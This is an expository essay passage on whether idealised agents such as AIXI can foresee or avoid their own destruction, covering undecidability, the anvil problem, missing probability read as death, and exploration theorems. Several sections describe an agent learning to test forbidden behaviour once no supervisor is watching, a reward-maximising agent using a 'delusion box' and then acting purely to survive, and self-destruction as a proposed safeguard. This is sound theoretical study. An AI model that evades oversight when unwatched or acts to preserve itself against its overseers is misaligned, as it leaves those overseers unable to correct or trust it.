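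The most useful reply is that an agent can reason about something without having a copy of it. To estimate how strongly a distant galaxy pulls on its neighbour, astronomers need little more than its mass and the distance between them. Many dangers can also be judged from a few facts. A full bath holds about 5 × 10²⁷ molecules of water, but a person needs only the temperature to know whether it will scald them. A robot needs one correct bit to know whether there is a shaft behind door 1.

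Wolpert accepts that his limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want answers to particular questions rather than to all questions. He also proves that for any single feature of the universe, there is a device that infers it. So for each particular question about death, his impossibility theorem allows a device that answers it. But a device in his sense is just a pair of mathematical functions, so the proof doesn't show that anyone could build one.

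These proofs show that some facts must stay unknown to any agent inside the world, but not that those facts decide whether it dies. The lamp and the trapdoor show that such facts can decide this if someone arranges the world that way.

Leaving things out of a model does cause problems. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent smaller than its world can't store even one fully accurate hypothesis about it. Many guarantees about Bayesian learning then fail, because they assume that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. In the bathroom, the water may be at a comfortable temperature while a faulty heater makes it electrically live. No theorem prevents the bather from discovering the fault, and an electrician could find it in minutes. The bather is in danger because their simple model of the bath includes temperature but not electricity.

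### A lever that starts a computer

Suppose the agent knows everything it needs to know and only has to calculate. A robot stands in front of a lever. Pulling it starts a computer with unlimited memory, and if the program ever halts, a press crushes the robot. If the program runs forever, nothing happens. The robot knows exactly how the computer works and has the complete program.

Some programs are easy to judge. The lever is lethal if the program counts down from 100 and then halts, and harmless if the program is a single instruction that repeats forever. A slightly longer program can be much harder to judge. For example, it might go through the even numbers from 4 upward and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding one.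 If Goldbach was right, the lever is harmless, but the robot needs a proof of his conjecture to be certain of that.

A cleverer robot might settle this case, but no method settles every case. Suppose a method, J, could take the full description of any lever and always correctly label it "lethal" or "harmless". An engineer could then build a lever whose computer applies J to a description of that same lever, since a program can contain its own description. If J outputs "lethal", the program loops forever. If J outputs "harmless", the program halts and the press comes down. J is wrong either way, so no such method exists. This argument adapts Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no single method gives the correct answer in every case.

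It is easier to confirm that a lever is lethal than that it is safe. The robot can simulate the program on its own computer. If the program halts after a billion steps, so will the simulation, and the robot will then know for certain that the lever kills. If the program never halts, the simulation never ends, and the robot never learns that the lever is safe, because even after a trillion steps the program might still halt.

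The robot could even build a list on which every lethal lever would eventually appear. It could simulate one step of the first lever's program, then two steps of each of the first two, then three steps of each of the first three, and so on. But no corresponding procedure would eventually list every harmless lever, which is the list that an agent looking for safe actions wants.

A time limit makes the question decidable. If "lethal" means that the lever kills within an hour, the robot can find out by simulating one hour of the computer's operation. But no general method is much faster than running the program, so a robot whose own computer is no faster than the lever's would need about an hour to check. If the program halts after a century, finding that out would take the robot about a century.

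### Moving particles and hidden states

An object that isn't a computer can pose the same danger. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed, in *Unpredictability and undecidability in dynamical systems*, that a single particle moving in three dimensions can carry out any computation. The digits of the particle's position serve as the computer's memory. One coordinate stores the digits to the left of where the computer is reading, and another stores the digits to the right. If the motion doubles one coordinate and halves the other, every binary digit shifts one place, as if the computer had moved one step along its memory.

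Whether the particle ever enters a certain region can then depend on whether a program ever halts. If the region contains a bomb's trigger, no general method can determine which starting positions will set off the bomb. Moore's result holds even if the agent knows the starting position exactly, whereas in a merely chaotic system a more accurate measurement extends the forecast a little.

But the construction requires the particle's position to have unlimited precision. In a box one metre wide, about 115 binary digits per coordinate specify a position to within the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to stop applying. If positions have no meaning below that scale, the particle can store only those digits, so it is not a computer with unlimited memory. Moore's theorem still holds as mathematics, but it is doubtful that any real particle could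 behave this way.

Undecidability can also arise in a world with only a few states, if the agent can't see which one it is in. In 1999 the computer scientists Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon studied such worlds in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. The agent in their model knows all the laws, including the probability of every outcome and every observation, but its observations give only partial information about the current state. They proved that when the agent has unlimited time to act, no general method can decide whether it has a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability. They proved the same for plans to avoid certain states, which could include death. Approximate versions of these problems are undecidable too.

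A world with finitely many states can still pose a problem with no general solution, because the agent must plan using probabilities, and these can take infinitely many values. For example, each time the robot's unreliable depth sensor reports "floor", the risk at door 1 falls to a new number, however many readings the robot has already taken. The method can't just check a finite list of situations, because the agent may never be in the same situation twice.

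The stricter standard of safety is easier to check in these worlds. An agent that wants a zero probability of ever dying needs to track only which states it might be in, not how likely each one is. With n states, there are at most 2^n − 1 collections of states it might be in. A computer can cross out every collection that includes death, then repeatedly cross out any collection in which every available action might lead to one already crossed out, until there are no more to remove. An agent whose possible states form one of the remaining collections can stay alive forever. A computer can therefore decide whether an agent can survive with a probability of exactly 100%, even though it is undecidable whether an agent can survive with a probability above 90%. In many worlds, however, no action will be safe enough to meet the stricter standard.

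A deadline makes the 90% question decidable as well, but answering it may take a lot of computation. Suppose the agent has two possible actions at each step and receives one of two possible observations before the next. A plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations. A five-step plan therefore contains 31 decisions, which allows about 2 billion plans, and extending it to ten steps raises those numbers to 1,023 decisions and about 10³⁰⁸ plans.

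Clever methods can avoid trying every plan, but their running time probably still grows explosively with the size of the problem. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning with hidden states up to a deadline is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and any amount of time. Most computer scientists believe that such problems require a running time that grows faster than any fixed power of their size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited time to prepare, an agent probably can't store the best plan in a form that it can consult quickly in every case.

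Their results show that much of the difficulty comes from the hidden state. An agent that can always see which state it is in can find the best plan efficiently by working backward from the deadline, as long as there are few enough states to go through one by one.

### Levers an agent can analyse

An undecidability proof rules out a single method that works for every lever. It doesn't show that any particular lever can't be analyzed, and a complete method may exist for limited families of levers.

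The simplest kind of theoretical computer is a Turing machine that reads and writes only 0s and 1s. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that any such machine with five internal states, starting from a blank memory, either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts. A robot that meets only levers with these five-state machines can find out for certain whether each lever is lethal by simulating its machine for that many steps, which takes a modern computer less than a second. The longest finite run of a six-state machine has more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below, which is too many to simulate.

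Every real computer has a finite memory. If it has N bits of memory and receives no input, it can take at most 2^N steps before it either halts or returns to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. Whether its program ever halts is therefore decidable. This helps little in practice, because a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. But engineers can prove things about much larger systems by designing them so that a proof is possible. For example, a program whose only loop counts down from a fixed number must halt.

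An agent can also avoid any action it can't prove safe. Suppose the robot searches systematically for a proof that the lever's program never halts, and pulls the lever only if it finds one. If its rules of proof never lead to false conclusions and its description of the lever is correct, it will never pull a lethal lever. But it will also leave infinitely many harmless levers alone. If it missed only finitely many, someone could add those to its rules. The robot could then determine whether any program halts by searching for a proof and simulating the program at the same time, which Turing proved impossible.

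That trade-off is good for many agents. An agent doesn't have to pull a lever wired to an unknown program, just as a person with bread in the house doesn't have to eat an unfamiliar mushroom. The trade-off stops working if every available action carries a danger that the agent can't analyse. Suppose a computer connected to the press is already running, and pulling the lever switches it off but starts another computer with a different program. Leaving the lever alone is then as risky as pulling it, and the robot may have no proof about either program.

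### When the danger depends on the agent's next move

Whether an action is lethal can depend on what the agent does afterward. To tell whether going through a door onto a narrow ledge would kill it, the robot has to know whether it will stop on the ledge or keep rolling.

The robot can find out whether the door is safe by planning backward. It first works out what it should do on the ledge, which is to stop. It then takes this decision as given and concludes that the door is safe. This works better than simulating itself, because an exact simulation of the robot deciding what to do would include the robot simulating itself, and so on. The mathematician Richard Bellman's equations extend this reasoning to long sequences of decisions. Wolpert cites them against an older claim that a prediction about someone's future can't take into account how that person will react to the prediction.

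By planning backward, the robot can work out what it should do on the ledge, but its brakes might fail or it might miscalculate when it gets there. Its own body and program are part of the state, and it may know as little about them as about the other side of the door. It can reduce this uncertainty by limiting its choices in advance, for example by setting its wheels to lock after half a metre.

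Reasoning about one's own choices can also go wrong in a way that more knowledge doesn't fix. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing, it will take the $5. The claim it proved would then be true, because it doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. So one can prove that if the claim has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any claim for which one can prove this is itself provable. With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

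Something similar could happen to a robot in a burning building with a safe exit. If the robot tries to prove what would happen at each door, it might find a proof that the exit would kill it. That proof would be valid only because the robot never goes through the exit. The robot would stay in the fire even though the proof contains no logical error and the robot may know every fact about the building.

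Making the agent less certain of what it will do often doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent confident that it will take the path on the left. It thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably do many other harmful things. It therefore expects the right-hand path to turn out badly, even if the path is harmless. One remedy is for the agent to sometimes choose at random, so that its expectations are based on experience of both paths. But if one path leads over a cliff, a random choice may kill it.

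## Can an agent that predicts only its own inputs foresee its own death?

AIXI, the ideal learner in the anvil dispute, starts without any picture of a world that contains it, unlike an agent that reasons about doors, levers and presses. It receives a stream of inputs and predicts which inputs would follow each action it might take. The dispute is over whether such an agent could ever come to expect the stream to end.

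### Predicting with every program at once

AIXI makes its predictions by a method that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, now known as Solomonoff induction. The inputs are a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode anything from a camera image to a temperature. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the string. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a string x is then

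M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over every program whose output begins with x. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

Suppose the inputs so far are 01010101. A 10-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 20-bit program prints 01 four times and then only 1s. Both fit the inputs, but the shorter one has 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

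Hutter added actions and rewards. In AIXI, each program receives the agent's actions and outputs the observations and rewards that follow. Write e for an observation together with its reward r, and let ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) be the total weight of the programs that output e₁…eₘ when they receive the actions a₁…aₘ. At time t, AIXI takes the action aₜ that maximises

Σ_eₜ max_aₜ₊₁ Σ_eₜ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

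where m is the last step it plans for. Each maximum is a choice the agent will make later, and each sum runs over inputs it doesn't control. Programs that got any part of the history wrong contribute nothing.

No computer can run AIXI, because there is no general method for telling which programs will go on producing output. A limited version, AIXItl, runs only programs up to l bits long, each for at most t steps. It still needs about t × 2^l steps for every decision, which is more than 10³⁰⁰ if l is 1,000.

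### The anvil

AIXI's formula doesn't represent the computer that evaluates it. The programs receive actions from outside, and AIXI assumes that the same formula will choose all its later actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

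The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent that predicts only its own inputs cannot understand threats to its own body. Bensinger set out the argument in *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. If AIXI were built into a robot, it could learn a great deal about the robot's circuits, as it could about any other object. When it considers dropping an anvil on them, its programs predict what it will see next. If it has only ever seen a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If grit has sometimes blurred its camera, it may expect a clearer view once the lens is gone. It might even expect to fly without a body's weight. Bensinger doesn't claim to know which of these AIXI would predict, only that it would not predict the end of its experience.

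### Repairs and replies

Xia first proposes to leave AIXI's beliefs alone and change its rewards. A supervisor lowers the reward a little as the robot lifts an anvil or approaches a volcano, until it learns to stop. Bensinger replies that a robot that rescues mountain climbers can't keep away from cliffs, because it has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement could kill it. The supervisor can also punish only what the supervisor recognises as dangerous, so AIXI learns to predict the supervisor's opinion instead of the danger. AIXI will also notice that a hand moves towards a button before each punishment. Once nobody is near the button, it has a reason to test whether it is still punished for approaching the edge, and it will find that it isn't.

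Small punishments also don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. To outweigh that possibility, AIXI would have to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could otherwise earn, and the robot might then base everything it did on avoiding that punishment. An infinite punishment would be worse, since any action with the slightest chance of incurring it would be infinitely bad.

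Xia answers that learning from rewards and Solomonoff induction are separate issues. AIXI ignores all rewards after its last planned step, which Xia thinks is as good as being dead. But the programmer sets that step in advance, and an anvil could fall on AIXI sooner. Xia then suggests deleting every program in which good rewards continue after the signs of imminent death. To do this, someone would have to list every sequence of camera images that can come just before a death.

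Xia also suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body breaks. Bensinger objects that if the fear is weak enough for AIXI to test, the tests will remove it. AIXI will never test a strong enough fear, but then its false belief about how the world works may distort its other predictions.

A more direct repair adds a third symbol, 2, to the 0s and 1s, and deletes every program that outputs a 0 or 1 after a 2. The 2 then behaves like death, because only more 2s can follow it. Programs that halt could also represent death, without a new symbol. Bensinger objects that AIXI will give death far too little weight under either approach.

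Suppose program A reproduces every input so far and then continues in the same way. Program B is the same but adds an instruction to stop when an anvil fills the camera's view. If the instruction takes 20 bits, B has about a millionth of A's weight. Both programs have predicted every input correctly, so experience has not changed this ratio and can't change it before the anvil lands.

Bensinger compares expecting death on such evidence to expecting the word "pineapple" after a series of numbers. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor may well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger agrees, but he doubts that a robot's inputs before a fall will look like a countdown. Its punishments have always stopped, so the shortest program will probably predict that the next one will stop too. He asks the reader to imagine getting strange burns and cuts all morning while trying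 to make toast. It would be easy to believe that another injury was coming, but hardly anyone would conclude that one more attempt would end the universe.

### Which program is shorter?

AIXI can consider endings without modification. In a comment on the dialogue, Wyeth notes that some programs loop forever without producing more output, so the standard mixture already includes histories that stop. He adds that an ending could be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases. The argument therefore depends on the weights the mixture gives its programs, and the example with programs A and B leaves out a difficulty with those weights.

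Suppose the shortest program for the robot's inputs simulates physics and then copies the voltage on the wire that runs from the camera to the computer. After the anvil lands, the simulation contains flattened metal and no such wire. The program might copy the voltage of whatever is left there, probably a constant zero, or it might search for the wire forever and output nothing more. To keep showing the laboratory, the program would need extra instructions, which would also add to its length.

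A commenter called Cyan made a similar objection to Bensinger, arguing that programs that predict continued experience have to treat the robot's computer as an exception to ordinary physics, which makes them longer. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program AIXI gives much weight to must already single out that computer, since it has to output exactly the inputs that arrive there.

Both points seem right, but they don't show which program is shorter. Even a gap of 20 bits might not settle the matter, because the program that stops under the anvil could be shorter than the other in one programming language and longer in another. On most questions, the agent's data eventually outweigh such differences, but no living agent has data about its own death.

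If the program predicts constant zeros, AIXI may avoid the anvil without having a concept of death. When zero is the lowest possible reward, an endless run of zeros is the worst future it can predict.

The robot might also learn from other robots. A commenter called cromulented doubted this, because the destruction of a twin is just one more input to the machine that sees it, and that machine keeps running. That is true, but AIXI is very good at generalising from its inputs. Another commenter, matheist, replied by imagining several AIXItl machines in a room with cameras, mirrors and cables that show each machine what the others receive. When an anvil flattens one machine, the others see its feed turn to garbage. One rule that covers all the machines is shorter than a separate rule for each, so the survivors may conclude that an anvil would do the same to them.

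Bensinger thinks AIXI cannot take this step, because it can't regard itself as one of the machines. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program in its mixture is a complete model of AIXI, and AIXItl is too large for its own mixture. Neither could therefore fully understand a copy of itself, but either might still learn what an anvil does to such a copy, which takes much less than a complete model.

According to Wyeth, Hutter expects that the anvil problem won't matter in practice, because an agent will form a model of its body by watching itself act. A person writing a note can see the pen, the hand and the words. AIXI would similarly observe the effects of its actions and find short programs that predict them. In Wyeth's summary, the model would cover the agent's hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions, which is the part the anvil would crush.

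An agent with several bodies could get evidence about its own death. In itaibn0's example, AIXI runs on machines in different places that share their data. Each time a machine breaks, AIXI finds that it can no longer see or do anything there. After losing three of eight machines, it would have some evidence about what would follow from losing all eight.

### Missing data or a wrong prior

Any learner can drop an anvil on itself out of ignorance. Cyan wrote that only precautions and constant parental supervision had kept Cyan's children from being maimed or killed by such mistakes. Bensinger distinguished two causes of error. A newborn might pull an anvil down because it has never seen a heavy object crush anything, and more data would correct that. AIXI might do it even after seeing all the available evidence, because its prior favours worlds in which its experience continues.

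Bensinger illustrates the difference with AIμ, an agent that knows the true laws of its world from the start and so never errs for lack of data. AIXI has to learn, but its designers meant it to be wrong only when its data mislead it, and a bias in the prior would defeat that purpose. Bensinger says his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one.

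The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart when they concern the agent's own death. An agent's history never includes its own death, so its beliefs about dying come entirely from its prior and from what it has seen happen to other things. More data will help if the prior lets the agent apply those observations to itself, but if the prior makes an exception for the agent, no amount of data will remove that exception.

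Bensinger proposes giving the agent beliefs about how its experience connects to the physical world. AIXI has a single fixed rule for this, that its inputs are whatever the program outputs. His agent would instead look for a simple world together with a simple "bridge" that identifies its inputs and thoughts with particular physical events. If the bridge identifies its thoughts with currents in a certain chip, then its thoughts end in any world where an anvil crushes that chip. Bensinger admits that the idea is informal and might turn out to have worse flaws than AIXI.

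### Missing probability as a chance of death

AIXI's mathematics may already contain an estimate of the agent's chance of dying, if Martin and colleagues are right to read missing probability that way. In ordinary probability, the probability of a string x equals the combined probability of its continuations, x0 and x1. In a semimeasure, the continuations may add up to less:

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1),

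and the empty string has a probability of at most 1. Suppose ν(01) = 0.5, ν(010) = 0.3 and ν(011) = 0.1. Once 01 has occurred, the next digit is 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to neither.

The agent acts as if this 0.2 were the probability of receiving zero reward forever, according to Martin and colleagues' equivalence theorem. AIXI can therefore respond to a risk of death without having a symbol for death.

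An odd consequence of the theorem is that shifting every reward by the same amount can change whether an agent prefers to live. Suppose a robot can run for ten more steps at a reward of 0.6 each, or jump off a cliff at once. Living is worth 6 and death is worth 0. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that the range is −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Living is worth −4, death is still worth 0, and the robot jumps. In a model with an explicit death state, the shift would also lower the reward in that state, so death would be worth −10 over the same ten steps and the robot would still prefer to live.

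Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that this effect could serve as a safeguard, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to find a way, before it could become a greater threat to people. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk.

It remains doubtful that the missing probability measures real danger. Wyeth and Hutter's paper on value under ignorance shows that AIXI's behaviour also fits their alternative reading, in which the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They calculate expected reward with the Choquet integral, a kind of average that in effect assumes the worst possible continuation wherever probability is missing. For AIXI's usual sum of rewards, this gives exactly the standard values. So when the lowest reward is 0, an agent that expects to die makes the same choices as one that doesn't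 know what will happen and assumes the worst. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the agent that expects to die would jump off the cliff, while the pessimistic agent would assume a reward of −1 at every later step and stay where it was.

### Why survivors grow confident

Even if the missing probability represents a risk of death, the agent's estimate of that risk shrinks as the agent survives. Every risky world has a safe counterpart that produces the same observations with the same relative probabilities but never ends. Martin and colleagues prove that the probability of the risky world relative to its counterpart never increases, and that it decreases each time the agent survives a real risk. Only the agent's death would favour the risky world, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

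Suppose a robot gives equal probability to two worlds that look identical. In one, every step is safe. In the other, each step kills the robot with probability 1/10. After it has survived n steps, Bayes' rule gives the risky world a probability of

0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 1),

and the robot's estimate of the risk at the next step is a tenth of that.

| Steps survived | Chance of lasting this long in the risky world | Probability given to the risky world | Estimated risk at the next step |
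|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the robot is in the risky world, the true risk is 10% in every row. After 50 steps, its estimate is too low by a factor of almost 200.

The robot's calculation is correct. If 1,000 robots start in each world, all 1,000 in the safe world and about five in the risky one are still running after 50 steps. A survivor that can't tell the worlds apart should put its chance of being in the risky world at about 0.5%, the figure in the table. That estimate is accurate across all the survivors, but it is far too low for the five in the risky world.

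Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate tends to zero in the long run. A robot with a constant 10% risk of dying at each step is certain to die eventually, so it will never reach that limit, and the gradual drift towards it matters more.

The drift affects only risks that the agent takes. In an example from the same paper, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, so it can keep believing for as long as it lives that the jump would kill it. It becomes sure that it is immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

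An agent can correct its estimate by observing the deaths of others, because it survives to see them. If the same laws apply to all robots and the robot sees another one die on the same path, it can immediately rule out the world in which that path is safe.

### Putting the agent inside its own model

An agent has a clearer reason to protect its computer if its hypotheses treat its program as part of the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied idealised agents, much like AIXI, whose code the environment could read and overwrite. The agents could also use a "delusion box" to set their own inputs. A reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself the highest reward at every step. After that, it could lose reward only if its code changed, so under reasonable assumptions it would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to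 survive.

Ring and Orseau wrote this vulnerability into the model. A simpler change is to let the agent's programs predict its actions as well as its inputs. The result, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, uses one Solomonoff mixture for the whole history, a₁e₁a₂e₂…, so each action the agent takes becomes evidence about which program it is part of. Wyeth and Hutter say that AIXI's failures as an embedded agent are "commonly asserted", and note that researchers usually assume, without proof, that the joint version fails too.

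Joint AIXI can provably fail in an extremely simple world. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the world returns the same digit as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct reward keeps dropping below a fixed level under 100%, however long the agent runs.

The proof lets an adversary choose the actions. This has some justification, because joint AIXI's own choices need not match any program in its mixture, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. But joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence of actions itself, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable worlds.

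Another of their theorems shows that if the agent's predictions are rescaled at each step to add up to 1, it eventually predicts any deterministic world correctly, whatever actions it takes, provided that its inputs never stop. Rescaling would not have corrected a lasting belief in the wrong digit, so the original shortfall in the world that echoes the agent's actions must be missing probability. On Martin and colleagues' reading, joint AIXI would keep suspecting that it was about to die in a harmless world. Rescaling removes this false suspicion, but it also removes the quantity that was supposed to represent death.

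An agent that predicts itself also risks the contradiction of the robot with the lamp and the trapdoor, because it might look up a prediction of its own output and do the opposite. Theorists avoid this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. The oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, which makes the probability exactly 1/2, so neither answer counts as false.

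With such an oracle, an agent like AIXI can be one of the programs in its own mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the method to Self-AIXI, an agent uncertain about both its own policy and its environment. The paper compares this to how people plan without knowing which strategy they will follow.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further by making the agent's hypotheses whole universes, each a program that generates the agent's actions together with everything else. The agent starts with Solomonoff's preference for short programs. A universe full of similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one where every agent is different, so the agent expects machines like itself to behave as it does.

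The paper uses this to explain how agents can cooperate, but it also bears on Bensinger's complaint that AIXI cannot learn about itself from its twin. If the agent's leading hypothesis is that it lives in a universe of similar robots, the destruction of one robot is evidence about all of them, including the agent.

The change also allows a program to stop where the agent's next action should come. In AIXI's mixture, only observations can fail to arrive, because the actions come from outside, but a program that generates a whole universe generates the actions too. One could read the missing probability at an action as the chance that the agent will no longer be able to act, which is closer to what death usually means.

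Whether any probability is missing depends on the oracle. A reflective oracle takes the probability of programs that never answer and divides it among the possible outputs, so none is missing. Meulemans and colleagues also construct a different oracle that leaves this probability unassigned.

The agent's predictions provably become accurate with probability 1 if the true universe is among its hypotheses. This guarantee covers only the history that actually unfolds, so an agent that has never jumped off a cliff could still be wrong about what would happen if it did. It would have to predict the outcome from what it had seen happen to other robots.

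## Can an agent find out what is lethal by trying things and surviving?

An agent with nobody to watch can still experiment, and it learns something from every action it survives. But even a careful agent can't rely on discovering the dangers before one of them kills it, as two very simple worlds show.

### Two buttons

A robot faces two buttons. In one world, the left button kills the robot and the right button gives a reward of 1 each time the robot presses it. In the other world, the buttons are swapped. Until the robot first presses a button, it sees the same things in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it presses the left button first with probability q, it dies on that first press with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one world the robot's chance of dying is 1/2 or more. Greater intelligence doesn't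 help, because the robot can only choose q.

If the robot also has a third button that is safe in both worlds and gives a reward of 0.5, it can press that button forever and stay alive. But a robot that knew which world it was in would earn 1 at every step. An agent's regret is the difference between what the best policy for its world would have earned and what the agent earned. A robot that presses only the safe button has a regret of 500 after 1,000 steps. It also learns nothing about which world it is in, because the safe button works the same way in both.

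Researchers usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. No policy achieves this in both button worlds. If the robot never tries an unknown button, it loses 0.5 at every step. If it might try one, then in at least one of the worlds it has a fixed chance of dying and losing 1 at every later step. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that no agent can keep its regret this low in every computable world, though some can in worlds that let them recover from their mistakes.

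In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) discuss the "Heaven or Hell problem", a version of the two buttons with unlimited gains and losses, and prove that a safe option doesn't solve it. In their model, an agent has a routine that works well in familiar situations. In each round, it meets a situation and either follows the routine or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Following the routine never gives more than 1, but it can give any negative amount. All the agent knows about unfamiliar situations is that the reward can change by at most L per unit of distance from familiar ones.

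Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces 100 rounds, all at a distance of 100. For all the agent knows, the routine might give a reward of 1 every time or −99 every time. An agent that always abstains loses 100 points if the routine would have worked, and one that follows it even once loses at least 99 if it doesn't work. Averaged over the two possibilities, every policy loses at least 49.5. If the distance grows with the number of rounds, this loss grows in proportion to that number.

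An irreversible choice can also leave an agent alive but unable to learn more. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with two unknown bits. The agent's first action reveals whichever bit it chooses, and it can learn nothing after that. If it reads the first bit with probability s and guesses whatever it hasn't read, it gets the first bit wrong with probability (1 − s)/2 and the second with probability s/2. At least one of these probabilities is 1/4 or more, however long the agent lives.

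### Doing as well as possible from here

Since no agent can guarantee low regret in worlds with traps, theorists have looked for a weaker guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, studied agents that eventually do as well as they still can. Let V(h) be the value of the agent's policy after the history h. This is a weighted average of its expected future rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Let V\*(h) be the value of the best possible policy from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable world,

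V\*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can make costly experiments forever, as long as they become rare enough.

Asymptotic optimality does not penalize past mistakes. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the example of an agent that kills itself at the first step and receives a reward of 0 from then on. The agent counts as asymptotically optimal because no policy could do better from that point.

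Cohen and colleagues describe three agents that meet the weak or the strong standard. The simplest uses Thompson sampling. It picks a possible world at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if it were in that world, then picks again. If this robot faces the three buttons and assigns both worlds equal probability, it immediately presses the button that gives reward in the world it picked. It dies with probability 1/2, although it could have pressed the safe button.

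The other two agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn a lot. If death appears to an agent as an endless run of zero rewards, the agent would learn which world it is in by pressing either unknown button. Its desire for information therefore gives it no reason to prefer the button that yields reward.

### Why such an agent must try everything

The theorem that these agents end up destroyed or incapacitated needs one assumption about the actual world, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Under this assumption, the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of receiving the highest possible reward forever. The agent may still get the highest reward infinitely often, as long as lower rewards keep making up some share of its future. The three known agents end up destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption.

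The proof uses a lemma about how much a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must explore. If a program can recognise some kind of situation from the agent's history, and that kind of situation recurs forever, then for any computable plan and any number of steps m, the agent will with probability 1 follow the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely many times.

Suppose a robot passes an open shaft every day and the plan is to jump in. To see why the lemma holds, suppose also that the robot has jumped three times, survived, and will never jump again.

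1. Consider a second world that is identical to the actual one until the fourth jump. After that jump, the robot receives the highest reward forever.
2. A program can generate the second world if one can generate the first, so the robot must be asymptotically optimal there too.
3. The robot never makes the fourth jump, so it has the same experiences in both worlds. By the No Heaven assumption, its value stays below 1 by some margin.
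4. In the second world, it could raise its value to 1 on any day by jumping. It therefore falls short of the best policy by at least that margin every day, forever, which an asymptotically optimal agent can't do.

So the robot must jump a fourth time. The same argument works for any number of earlier jumps, including zero, so the robot must also make the first one. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer plans by induction. If the agent completes all but the last step infinitely often, the single-step argument applies to the last step.

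The standard covers every computable world, so it makes no difference how improbable the agent thinks the second world is. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to test by jumping. He thought it very unlikely and didn't try, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful and would never know.

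The theorem follows from the lemma. Suppose that a plan, carried out from some recurring situation, destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time. By the lemma, the agent carries out this plan infinitely often. Its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows.

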